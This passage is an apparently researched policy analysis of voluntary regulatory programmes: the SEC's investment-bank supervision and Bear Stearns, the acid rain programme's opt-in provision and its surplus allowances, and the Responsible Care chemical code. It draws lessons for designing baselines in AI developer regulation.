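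A broker-dealer must hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly its liquid net worth after deductions for losses it might suffer on its positions. The standard rule sets these deductions, called haircuts, as fixed percentages. Under the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), a broker-dealer could instead model the loss on its positions that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding over ten business days, and deduct at least three times that amount for market risk. The SEC expected the new method to reduce deductions substantially.

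To qualify, a broker needed at least $1 billion of capital before these deductions and $500 million after them. It had to notify the SEC if its capital before deductions fell below $5 billion. Its parent had to run a group-wide system for managing risk, report a Basel capital ratio every month and let SEC examiners inspect its books. The SEC also expected the parent to keep that ratio at 10% or more and to hold enough liquid assets to last a year without unsecured loans.

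### Why all five joined

The main attraction of voluntary supervision was access to Europe. EU law required financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group, and American investment banks had none that the EU would accept. According to a companion rule from the SEC (2004), the firms feared that without one they would face extra capital charges or have to set up a separate European holding company.

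Any of the investment banks could instead have met the requirement by buying a small bank, which would have put the whole group under the Federal Reserve. Sirri says they didn't want this, and describes the Fed's examiners as more or less living at the banks they supervise. A 1999 law had also created a separate voluntary regime under the SEC. But the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said in a May 2008 speech that investment banks that owned certain specialised banks couldn't use it.

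Lower capital requirements were a second motive, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). But officials at one former member told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that their firm had wanted another way to measure whether it had enough capital, and had not joined in order to borrow more (*Financial Markets Regulation*, 2009). This is weak evidence, because by then the crisis had made it embarrassing to admit to joining for that reason. The European requirement is a more convincing explanation because it applied to all the firms and they could not easily avoid it.

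### Bear Stearns met the requirements and collapsed

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, lost its funding in the week of 10 March 2008. JP Morgan agreed to buy it that weekend, with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. It had $21 billion of liquidity in early March, when the requirement was $5 billion.

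The liquidity rules assumed that lenders might refuse unsecured loans for a year but would still lend against good collateral. In March 2008, lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against high-quality securities worth more than the loan. The firm's private planning had been more pessimistic than the test the SEC relied on. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that from November 2006 the firm was trying to arrange committed secured loans, and that its own 60-day stress test did not assume secured funding would always be available.

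Investors were also growing doubtful about Bear Stearns. By March 2008 one of its recently issued ten-year bonds yielded 4.6 percentage points more than US government debt, up from 3.62 points at issue, while the firm's capital ratio still met the 10% standard. A finance professor hired by the Inspector General found no sign that SEC staff had pressed the firm to raise more equity before that month.

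SEC staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns. The firm's holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and exceeded its internal limits. Its risk managers at times lacked expertise in these securities, and they sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The staff discussed such risks but made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings.

The programme had about 25 staff for five of the largest financial firms in the country. In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspecting the parent companies from one SEC office to another. The new inspection team had seven people, and by mid-September 2008 it had not completed any inspections. Problems from earlier inspections also went unresolved because each office thought following them up was the other's job.

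The SEC approved four of the five firms before it finished the inspections meant to verify their applications. It approved Bear Stearns before sending the firm the formal letter listing the problems inspectors had found.

The Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse. Managers in the SEC division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed, although they accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to them. Their objection matters more for what tougher supervision would have achieved than for the dates of approvals or the number of completed inspections.

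### The end of the programme

The other four firms left the old regulatory structure for investment banks within a week. On 15 September 2008, Lehman Brothers announced it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced it would buy Merrill Lynch. On 21 September, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which made the Fed their main supervisor.

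That left the SEC with no investment bank to supervise under the programme, and Cox closed it later that month. He said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the programme had been flawed from the start because firms could opt in or out. In July he had asked Congress to make such supervision compulsory. Several brokers owned by bank holding companies were still using the model-based capital method in 2009.

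### Did the rule raise leverage?

A popular account is that the 2004 rule caused a jump in leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity. The blog This Modern World, summarising a New York Times story, described a change from 12:1 to as much as 40:1. Bear Stearns was at about 33:1 before it collapsed, so a roughly 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity.

The Inspector General's report partly supported this account. It listed a limit of 15 to 1 on a broker's debt relative to its net capital among the old requirements, and noted that the new programme had no leverage limit. But the old rule let brokers instead hold net capital of at least 2% of certain sums connected with customers' accounts, or $250,000 if that was more. SEC staff told GAO that most brokers with customer accounts chose this option. The 15 to 1 limit also applied to the broker, whereas Bear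 Stearns's 33 to 1 was for the whole group. According to GAO, neither the brokers nor their parents had an explicit limit on simple leverage before or after the programme began.

GAO's figures for four of the groups, from their annual reports, also fit poorly with a sudden release from an old limit.

| Assets divided by equity | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
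| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

Three of the four firms had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006. Leverage rose after the SEC began approving firms in December 2004, but it had already been rising, and more than two-thirds of the average increase between 2004 and 2007 came in the final year. Some of that final-year increase may have come from losses, which raise leverage by reducing equity, rather than from decisions to borrow more. Ten large banks and securities firms wrote down more than $88 billion in the second half of 2007.

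The rule could still have contributed, because smaller deductions allow a broker to hold larger positions with the same capital. SEC staff told GAO that the brokers generally hadn't used the new method to do this, and that most of their leverage came from customer loans and other secured transactions. But the staff were defending their own programme, and figures for whole groups can't show what happened inside the brokers.

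The SEC had no statutory authority over the parent companies, so Sirri argues that it could not have stopped them from borrowing. But it also had no statutory power to make a parent hold a pool of liquid assets, and it obtained that as a condition of joining the programme. It could have asked for a leverage limit in the same way. According to GAO, it chose not to, partly because a simple ratio treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move assets off their balance sheets. It is therefore fairer to criticise the SEC for failing to ask for a limit than for removing one.

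### A choice that did not separate the firms

The case provides very little evidence about whether voluntary supervision attracts risky firms. All five firms joined, so joining did not distinguish the risky ones from the safe ones, and there is no group of similar investment banks that refused. The firms' main reason for joining also had no obvious connection with risk, since a cautious investment bank with a London office needed a supervisor as much as a reckless one did.

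The collapses don't change this, because AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were not in the programme, also got into severe trouble in 2008. The Inspector General identified other large firms that held customers' money and had no supervisor for the whole group, but they can't serve as a comparison group because most were ineligible to join and the audit didn't assess their risks.

The case also cannot show how much the programme changed the firms' behaviour. Nothing equivalent to the German banks' waiting loans shows how these investment banks would have behaved without SEC supervision, and comparing their leverage before and after they joined mixes the programme's effects with those of a credit boom and then a crisis.

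Although everyone wanted membership, outsiders could have learned something from it if the SEC had inspected applicants thoroughly and turned some away. But the SEC approved most of them before finishing its inspections, so approval showed little more than that a firm had applied and was large enough to qualify.

### The freedom to withdraw

SEC staff told the Inspector General that a firm's ability to leave created tension whenever they wanted to impose tougher requirements. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor wants a firm to hold $4 billion more equity in place of debt, and equity costs the firm five percentage points a year more than debt. Complying would then cost $200 million a year. If leaving would cost only $150 million a year, through higher capital requirements and restrictions in Europe, the firm will leave. A supervisor would normally demand the most extra capital from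 the riskiest firm, so that firm has the strongest reason to leave. A voluntary regime can therefore lose the firms that most need supervising, even if every firm joined at the start.

None of the five firms is known to have left the programme over an SEC demand, and their need for a supervisor acceptable to the EU gave the agency some bargaining power. The SEC sometimes got results. Its reviews across the five firms led four of them to change their capital calculations, and the one firm that fell below the 10% ratio later restored it. But the SEC apparently never tested how far its power went with Bear Stearns, since it made no effort to limit the firm's mortgage holdings or reduce its leverage. Cox's explanation that the programme failed because it was voluntary is therefore incomplete. He also had reason to prefer it, because he had moved the parent-company inspections to a team that completed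 none in the next 18 months.

Sirri suggests that if the SEC hadn't stepped in, Congress might have acted or the firms might eventually have accepted supervision by the Federal Reserve. The voluntary programme satisfied the EU and so removed one source of pressure for either outcome, which may have been a less visible drawback. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the separate SEC regime created in 1999, according to the notice *Rescission of Supervised Investment Bank Holding Company Rules*. The Act allows a securities company that needs a group supervisor under foreign law to register for supervision by the Fed, the option the investment banks had avoided in 2004.

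## The US acid rain programme: power plants that opted in early

The cases of the German banks and the American investment banks provide little evidence about which firms a voluntary regime attracts. The US acid rain programme provides better evidence. From 1995 it was compulsory for 263 generating units, and the owners of others could join early. Records cover both the units that joined and the eligible units that stayed out. Units in the programme also had continuous monitors on their chimneys, so their owners had little scope to understate emissions as the German banks had understated default risk.

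### Tradable allowances

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls as acid rain. Earlier American rules limited how much a power plant could emit for each unit of fuel, or required particular equipment. As Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues (2000) explain in *Markets for Clean Air*, a 1990 law instead limited the total tonnage emitted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues allowances, each of which permits its holder to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide in a given year or later. Within thirty days of the end of each year, the owner of a generating unit must hand over one allowance for every ton the unit emitted. The owner can sell or save leftover allowances, and buy more if there are too few. This is an outcome standard, since the owner decides whether to install exhaust-cleaning equipment, switch to coal with less sulphur, or buy allowances.

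The first phase of the programme, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 of the largest and dirtiest units (a unit is a boiler and its generator) at 110 power plants. For most of these units, the annual allocation was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu (a measure of heat) multiplied by the unit's average fuel use in 1985–87. The second phase, from 2000, covered nearly all power plants that burn fossil fuels.

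The penalties discouraged cheating and running short of allowances. A unit without enough allowances owed $2,000 for each missing ton and lost the same number of allowances the next year, according to *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, a working paper by the economist Juan-Pablo Montero on the programme's first year. By comparison, an allowance cost about $129 in 1995.

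### Joining early

The Substitution provision let a company that owned or operated one of the 263 units bring in other units it controlled, up to five years before the law required them to comply. The aim was to save money. Suppose one of the 263 units must spend $200 to remove a ton of sulphur dioxide, while another unit could do it for $50. If the second unit joins and makes the cut, it can pass its spare allowance to the first. Total emissions stay the same and the company saves $150. The U.S. Code allows a substitution only if the units together achieve at least the reduction they would have achieved without it.

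To keep total emissions the same, the EPA would have to give each joining unit one allowance for each ton it would have emitted outside the programme. Nobody can observe these counterfactual emissions, so the EPA used past emissions instead, which are a poor substitute if a unit's emissions have since changed.

A hypothetical unit burns 20 trillion Btu of coal a year. At its historic rate of 2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, it emitted 20,000 tons, so it receives 20,000 allowances if it joins. By 1995 its owner has switched to a cheaper coal that happens to contain less sulphur, and the unit emits only 15,000 tons. If the unit joins, its owner can sell 5,000 allowances for $645,000 without changing anything at the plant. Whoever buys them can emit 5,000 more tons, so total emissions end up 5,000 tons higher than if the unit had stayed out.

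Suppose instead that the unit's emissions had risen to 25,000 tons, and that it could remove 4,000 of those tons for $55 each. At a price of $129, those cuts would be worth $296,000 more than they cost. But the unit would start 5,000 allowances short, at a cost of $645,000, so it would lose $349,000 by joining. It therefore stays out and doesn't make the cuts, even though they are cheap.

In general, if a unit receives A allowances, has counterfactual emissions of u, and can cut q tons at a cost of c each, then at an allowance price of p it gains

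p(A − u) + (p − c)q.

The first part is the value of an error in the baseline, and the second is the profit from real emissions cuts. Congress wanted units to join for the profit from real cuts, but the gain from a baseline error can easily be larger.

Montero calls it adverse selection when the programme attracts units with surplus allowances. Like high-risk customers in an insurance market, these units are the ones on which the other side of the bargain loses most, though they are not necessarily the dirtiest.

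Owners could also wait to see how their emissions turned out. The federal regulation, *Phase I substitution plans* (eCFR), let a company with conditional approval activate its plan as late as 60 days before the deadline for handing over allowances. That was around the start of December, when the company already knew most of the year's emissions. It could also withdraw a unit for that year by the same date if it gave back the allowances, although Montero reports that withdrawing involved appreciable administrative costs.

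Letting units choose whether to join makes the baseline too generous for those that do, even if it is right on average across all eligible units. Suppose emissions have risen 5,000 tons above the baseline at half of the eligible units and fallen 5,000 tons below it at the other half, and none can cut emissions cheaply. The baseline's average error is zero, but only the units whose emissions fell will join, and each will receive 5,000 surplus allowances.

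### The units that joined

Montero identified 620 units that were eligible to join because they shared an owner, operator or parent company with a unit that was required to join. Of these, 182 joined and 438 stayed out. A few of the 182 joined under a closely related provision, but Montero treats all 182 alike.

| | Joined (182 units) | Stayed out (438 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1985, tons | 1,377,000 | 2,104,000 |
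| Emissions in 1993, tons | 973,000 | 2,505,000 |
| Emissions in 1995, tons | 853,000 | 2,884,000 |
| Average emission rate in 1985, pounds per million Btu | 2.32 | 1.29 |
| Average emission rate in 1995, pounds per million Btu | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| Fuel use in 1995 compared with 1985–87 | 11% higher | 42% higher |

The units that opted in had emitted more per unit of fuel than those that stayed out, but their emissions were falling. By 1993, before any of them had to comply, they emitted 29% less than in 1985, while the units that stayed out emitted 19% more. Much of that increase came from heavier use, since the average emission rate at these units fell. A baseline in total tons therefore discouraged units that were running more from joining, even if their fuel was getting cleaner.

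Emissions had fallen earlier mainly because railways cut their rates for carrying low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming, and plants in the Midwest switched to it to save money. Some states had also tightened their own limits.

### Estimating the counterfactual

In 1995 the joiners received 1,329,000 allowances and emitted 853,000 tons, a difference of 476,000. Montero estimated how much of that difference would have occurred anyway and so cannot be credited to the provision.

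The estimate starts from 1993. The EPA began accepting applications that February and needed at least six months to approve them, so Montero assumed that the provision had not yet affected emissions. Emissions depend on how much fuel a unit burns and how much sulphur dioxide it emits per unit of fuel, and Montero tested the effect of joining on each separately across 1,852 units. Joining had no significant effect on fuel use, so the counterfactual uses the fuel each unit actually burned in 1995.

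Montero predicted a unit's 1995 emission rate from its 1993 rate and other characteristics, such as its distance from the Powder River Basin, whether it already had cleaning equipment and whether it faced a state limit. After controlling for these, he found that joining lowered a unit's 1995 rate by about 21% of its 1993 rate. Removing this effect gives an estimate of about 1,079,000 tons for what the 182 units would have emitted if none had joined.

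The plants that opted in cut about 226,000 tons because of the provision, with a 95% range of 74,000 to 378,000. They also received about 250,000 more allowances than they would have needed to cover their emissions without it. The two figures must add up to the recorded difference of 476,000 between their allowances and actual emissions, so the same range implies a surplus of 98,000 to 402,000 allowances, which is substantial even at the low end.

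The method attributes to the provision any change at the joining units between 1993 and 1995 that the other variables don't explain. If some owners were about to switch coal anyway because an old supply contract was ending, they would have been especially keen to join, and Montero would have counted their cuts as an effect of joining. The true surplus would then be larger than 250,000.

Montero tested for this by checking whether the joiners had already been on a different path between 1988 and 1993, and found that they had not after accounting for the same factors. This is evidence against a long-running difference in trends, but it can't rule out a change that began after 1993. The method could also err in the other direction, because it treats any cuts that owners made before 1993 in expectation of joining as cuts they would have made anyway.

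The 250,000 is also a net figure. Some units joined even though they received fewer allowances than their counterfactual emissions, so the other joiners' surplus was larger than 250,000.

### Why they joined

Montero estimated how a unit's characteristics affected its chance of joining, using 316 coal-fired units with data on the cost of control. An average unit had a predicted chance of 32%. Raising its surplus relative to its size by one standard deviation increased the chance to 84%, and raising its 1993 emission rate by one standard deviation increased it to 70%. A high emission rate is a rough sign of cheap cuts, because a dirty unit has more ways to improve. Both motives therefore mattered, but the surplus appears to have mattered more.

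Some owners had a third motive, which concerned a different pollutant. If a unit with a certain type of boiler joined by January 1995, it had to meet limits on nitrogen oxides early but was permanently exempt from the stricter limits due later. A few units joined apparently for this reason, despite a large shortage of sulphur dioxide allowances. Montero expected them to leave after a year. Their membership is little guide to the risk that the regime was meant to control, as with the investment banks that needed a supervisor acceptable to Europe.

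The model correctly classified 81% of the 316 units. Guessing that none joined would have been right for 64%, so the financial motives explain a good deal. Voluntary schemes don't always produce this kind of selection, since Montero cites an earlier study that found none in the EPA's 33/50 programme.

### Cost savings and extra emissions

The joiners' cuts of 226,000 tons let utilities meet the limit more cheaply, but they did not make the air cleaner, because every ton cut freed an allowance for someone else to use. The 250,000 surplus allowances also saved utilities money, by letting them pollute more. Montero's central calculation weighs both savings against the harm from the extra pollution.

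| | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from cheaper cuts | 226,000 tons × ($129 − $55) | +16.7 |
| Cost of cuts that utilities no longer had to make | 250,000 tons × $129 | +32.3 |
| Harm from extra emissions | 250,000 tons × $300, discounted over five years at 8% | −51.0 |
| Net benefit | | −2.0 |

The 95% range for the net benefit runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so on these assumptions the provision may have done slightly more good than harm. The result depends heavily on the assumed harm of $300 a ton, which is roughly what people expected an allowance to cost when Congress set the limit. With the other figures unchanged, the provision breaks even if a ton of sulphur dioxide does $288 of harm. Montero cites two estimates of health damage, and both are above that level, at $314 a ton and, from the EPA, $2,326 a ton. The EPA's estimate would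 make the loss about $350 million. A net loss therefore seems likely, especially as the calculation leaves out what the EPA spent on running the provision.

The surplus allowances were also worth $32.3 million to the companies that received them. Economists call such a gain an information rent, meaning money a firm earns because the regulator doesn't know its true position. Here companies earned it for reductions they would have made without the provision.

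The effect on the programme as a whole was small. Cuts at the units that opted in made up less than 6% of the 3.9 million tons the programme removed in 1995. The surplus equalled about 7% of the 3.4 million allowances companies had saved by the end of that year.

The EPA also had some excuse for the generous baselines, since few people foresaw how far cheap western coal would spread and the agency had forecast a rise in emissions. *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation* (Montero 1997), an earlier version of the study, noted that the balance of costs and benefits might differ if judged in advance. If emissions had risen as forecast, past emissions would have been a strict baseline for most units. But the owners' freedom to wait would still have worked against the regulator, because units mostly stay out when their emissions rise unexpectedly but can opt in and collect surplus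 allowances when their emissions fall.

### Tightening the baseline

The EPA first based allowances on the lower of a unit's actual and legally allowed emission rates for 1985. Environmental groups went to court, arguing that this would create unneeded allowances. The EPA soon saw a similar problem with the related provision, which let an obliged unit name another unit to generate power in its place. In its proposal in the Federal Register (1993), it complained that utilities were "actively seeking" such arrangements to create new allowances.

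After a settlement, the EPA changed the Substitution rule to use the lowest of four rates:

- the actual rate in 1985
- the legally allowed rate in 1985
- the actual rate in 1989 or 1990, whichever was higher
- the strictest federal or state limit for 1995–99 that was already law on 15 November 1990.

Suppose the invented unit's four rates were 2.4, 3.0, 2.0 and 2.5 pounds per million Btu. The old rule would have given it 24,000 allowances, and the new one gives it 20,000. The unit emits 15,000 tons, so its surplus falls from 9,000 to 5,000. The new rule can't remove the rest, because none of the four rates reflects anything the owner did after 1990.

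When the EPA (1994) announced the change, it was too optimistic in expecting that substitution plans would no longer create excess allowances. But some of the 1995 surplus may have come from the old rule, because an earlier partial settlement let certain units keep the more generous allocation at first. In its January 1994 notice, *Acid Rain Program* (1994), the agency had asked for views on whether companies should eventually give such allowances back.

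The regulation was stricter for units that joined by contract and had no owner or operator in common with an obliged unit. Such a unit had to accept an emission rate limit no higher than 70% of the lowest of several past rates, including its average over the latest four quarters. Its owner also had to describe how it would meet the limit and show that it would not take those measures unless the unit joined. These rules address adverse selection more directly because they use recent data and require evidence of what the owner would otherwise have done, though such evidence is hard to check. Six of the 42 utilities that used the provision brought in units this way.

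### The price of attracting cheap cuts

A stricter baseline reduces the surplus but also keeps out some units that could cut emissions cheaply. *Optimal Design of a Phase-in Emissions Trading Program with Voluntary Compliance Options* (Montero, 1997) treats this as a trade-off between keeping the cost of cuts low and limiting information rent.

Three more invented units illustrate the trade-off. All have the same emission history, so the regulator must give them the same number of allowances. Without the scheme, they would now emit 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 tons. Each can cut 4,000 tons at $55 a ton, and allowances sell for $129.

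| Allowances for each unit | Units that join | Tons they cut | Net surplus allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | The 15,000-ton unit | 4,000 | 0 |
| 18,000 | The 15,000-ton and 20,000-ton units | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 23,000 | All three | 12,000 | 9,000 |

Raising the allocation from 15,000 to 18,000 allowances brings in another 4,000 tons of cheap cuts and adds only 1,000 surplus allowances. Raising it further to 23,000 brings in another 4,000 tons but adds 8,000 surplus allowances. Most of the extra allowances go to units that would have joined anyway.

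The regulator can avoid the trade-off if it also controls the allowances of firms obliged to take part. It can then give volunteers enough allowances for all of them to join and reduce the obliged firms' allowances by the expected surplus, as Montero (2004) explains in *Markets for Environmental Protection*. In the example, it would issue 23,000 allowances to each volunteer and cut the obliged firms' total by 9,000. All the cheap cuts would take place without raising total emissions. The obliged firms would bear the cost, which they would presumably resist.

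A regulator that can change only the volunteers' allocation does best to tighten it until the benefit of a smaller surplus just matches the loss from keeping out units that could cut emissions cheaply. The EPA was roughly in this position, because Congress had written the main allocation formula for the obliged units into the law.

### Industrial plants stayed away

A separate programme invited factories and other small sources that the law did not cover at all. It was much less popular, and by late 1996, according to Montero, only three industrial plants had found it worth joining. The EPA had approved two of them, an Alcoa site in Indiana and a DuPont site in Tennessee.

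Factories were harder to assess than power stations. In *Opting Into the Acid Rain Program* (1995), EPA accepted that it had no single reliable database of factories' past emissions, and that applicants would have some incentive to overstate them. It therefore reviewed each application separately and required applicants to prove their figures. It could inspect the site and ask for fuel purchase records, as well as data from before and after 1985–87 in case those years were unusually high.

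Members also had to monitor their emissions continuously. If a factory shut down a boiler or used it less, it had to give up the allowances it no longer needed. Without that rule, a company could have moved production to a site outside the programme, kept emitting as before and sold the unused allowances.

These checks probably reduced the risk of overpayment, but they also made joining expensive. Montero suggests that administrative costs, doubts about approval and low allowance prices may each have kept factories out, but does not estimate how much each mattered. Three applicants are too few to show whether the checks kept out mainly factories with inflated baselines or also those that could have cut emissions cheaply.

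### Choosing a baseline for AI

An AI regulator that rewarded improvement would face the same problem with baselines. Suppose it offers fewer inspections to any developer that cuts its models' rate of dangerous answers by 30% from the previous year. A developer whose next model already meets that target will join and change nothing. One whose models have become more dangerous may stay out even if it could make them safer cheaply. Developers also replace models much faster than utilities replace boilers, so a baseline would go out of date sooner.

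The regulator could make developers decide before they test the next model, which would remove the advantage of waiting. It could also compare joiners with the general trend rather than with their own past. Montero could compare the joiners with 438 eligible units that stayed out, but there are so few frontier developers that if most of them joined, almost none would be left to show the trend.

The Substitution rule relied on emission rates and limits from 1990 or earlier, so utilities could not raise their baselines after seeing the rule. An AI developer that knows its next round of tests will set its baseline can postpone a fix until afterwards, or search unusually hard for failures in that round. Either tactic is a form of moral hazard and would make later improvement look larger than it was. Results from before the baseline rule was announced would be safer to use, provided the developer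 had run comparable tests then.

A baseline also has to allow for growth. A developer with rapidly growing use will probably stay out, as the busier power plants did, if the baseline limits the total number of dangerous answers. Limiting the share of answers that are dangerous would let that developer join, but the total harm may grow even as the share falls.

Companies can also exploit partial coverage by moving activity outside it. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1995) describes how a company could have shifted generation from a unit obliged to join the programme to one outside it, and kept the allowances. The agency therefore made companies surrender some allowances if their obliged units ran less than before. A developer that put only its public chatbot under a regime could similarly move its riskiest work to models it uses internally. To prevent this, the regulator would need to cover the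 whole company or track where the work moves.

AI regulators can't copy the programme's continuous monitoring, because no instrument measures how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Montero (2004) observes that permit markets have operated almost entirely where regulators can monitor emissions closely, as at power plants and refineries. An exception is Santiago, Chile, where the regulator could not continuously monitor about 600 smaller sources. It inspected them once a year and used facts such as size and fuel to estimate the most each could emit. A training compute threshold, like the one in SB 53, is a similar proxy, because it indicates what a model might be capable of, not how much harm it does. Montero shows that when a regulator relies on such proxies, tradable permits can lead to more pollution than a uniform standard, because firms have more freedom to change their output, which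 the regulator doesn't observe.

The acid rain programme also had a common unit. A ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant counted the same as a ton from any other, so Montero could count the surplus and put a price on the damage. AI regulators have no agreed way to compare one developer's better protection against cyberattacks with another's greater risk of helping somebody make a biological weapon. If they gave a developer too much credit for an improvement, they would struggle to measure the mistake.

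## Voluntary environmental programmes: Responsible Care, 33/50 and Performance Track

Power companies that opted into the acid rain programme accepted continuous monitoring and a penalty for every missing allowance, but most voluntary environmental programmes have neither. Firms promise to do better than the law requires, often on terms they set themselves, and get good publicity or easier treatment in return. AI developers' voluntary safety commitments work in much the same way. The EPA alone had created more than sixty of these environmental programmes by the mid-2000s, according to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014).

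Economists can check some of the promises against the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, American factories that handle more than a certain amount of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the inventory, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. The factories supply the figures themselves.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created Responsible Care in October 1989. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had a stake in how its competitors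 behaved.

Responsible Care members promised to follow six management-based codes containing more than 100 practices. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste, but each company chose its own target and how to reach it. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

In return, members could tell customers and neighbours that they took part. If a member had an accident, it could defend itself by arguing that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. Members also got the usual trade association services, such as lobbying and workshops.

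Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, since it limits how competitors can punish each other. Trade associations also depend on their members' fees, so expelling members costs them money.

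### Which companies belonged

King and Lenox matched the emissions reports to data on company size, producing a sample of 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The 130 firms that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. A plant counted as dirty if it emitted more than predicted, since comparing raw tonnages would mostly have shown that big plants pollute more. They separately measured how dirty each line of business was, because making artificial fibres, for instance, releases far more dangerous chemicals than bottling industrial gases.

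Firms that were dirty by the first measure and firms in dirty lines of business were more likely to be members. The table converts the published coefficients into chances of membership in 1990. It starts from a firm that is average on every measure, with about 140 employees, and changes one measure at a time by one standard deviation.

| Firm | Chance of membership |
|---|---|
| Average on every measure | 3.2% |
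| Dirtier than its size and line of business predict | 4.9% |
| In a dirtier line of business | 9.2% |
| Larger (about eight times as many employees) | 8.9% |

Polluting heavily for its type raised a firm's chance of membership by half, a smaller effect than that of size or line of business. Firms with well-known names and firms that concentrated on chemicals also joined more often. These firms lose most when the whole industry looks bad, so they had reason to join however clean they were.

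King and Lenox interpret the pattern as adverse selection. The 1990 figures are weak evidence for that, because Responsible Care was a condition of belonging to an association founded in 1872, and most of the 130 members had joined before the code existed. In another dataset, the association had 126 member firms in 1988, the year before the code, and 142 in 2001, so the code can't have caused very many firms to join or leave.

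The firms that joined later are more informative because they knew about the code when they signed up. Those that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the coefficient was about half as large and only just statistically significant. Clean members did not rush to leave, and the firms that quit were dirtier than the firms outside. The code seems to have failed to keep dirty firms out, and it may have attracted a few more.

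Alternatively, members may have looked dirtier than other firms simply because they reported their emissions more fully.

### Whether members improved faster

A code that attracts heavily polluting firms could still be useful if it leads them to pollute less. King and Lenox tested this by tracking yearly changes in each firm's emissions relative to others in its industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year (95% range roughly 0.02 to 0.07). At that rate, a member would fall about a quarter of a standard deviation further behind in six years.

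The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version of the test, which compares each firm only with itself at other times. But that version relies entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect a difference. King and Lenox sensibly put more weight on the absence of any benefit than on the apparent harm.

Before 1990, the association's members improved at about the same rate as non-members. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. One possible explanation is moral hazard, in which membership reduced the pressure on firms to improve. King and Lenox suggest another, that the programme drew the attention of activists and regulators to the firms outside it, which then had to clean up. In that case the programme did some good, but comparing members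 with non-members hides it, because the programme affected non-members too.

### Separating selection from conduct

Members and non-members differed in ways that may have affected how quickly they could cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for these differences in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001.

Their method relies on the fact that companies decide whether to join, while pollution comes from individual plants. Suppose Dow has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Following the code then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to be a member. If it is, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants owned by non-members should show how membership itself affects a plant's pollution, separately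 from the kind of company that joins. To predict membership, they also used whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed and whether it had been a member the year before.

Membership was associated with about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee before the correction. Afterwards, the difference was between 3% and 5% and not statistically significant, with a 95% range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. On these figures, most of the gap came from which firms joined rather than from the effect of membership.

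That split does not appear in the final version of the study, published in 2013. Using a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the final version estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. The results changed too much between versions to show how much was selection and how much was moral hazard. Neither version found that the code reduced average pollution.

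One weakness of the method is that it relies heavily on a firm's membership in the previous year, which raises an otherwise average plant's predicted chance of being in the programme from 1.7% to 91%. Any hidden reasons the firm had for joining last year probably still apply this year. Controlling for each plant's past pollution helps, though perhaps not completely. The analysis also assumes that a clean-up at one plant has no effect on the others, but a company with one environmental budget might well spend less on its Louisiana plant to pay for a clean-up in New Jersey.

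The average also hid variation between plants. In the earlier version, the plants with the highest past pollution did best under the code, while cleaner plants tended to get worse. Companies with dirty plants could presumably learn things from the association's workshops that companies with clean plants already knew.

Accidents are a partial exception to this discouraging record. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* studied workplace accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital, and judged the code more favourably. This makes some sense, because an explosion injures a company's own staff and stops production, so managers already want to prevent it and will use good advice on how to. Routine emissions, by contrast, mostly harm other people.

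### Whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins

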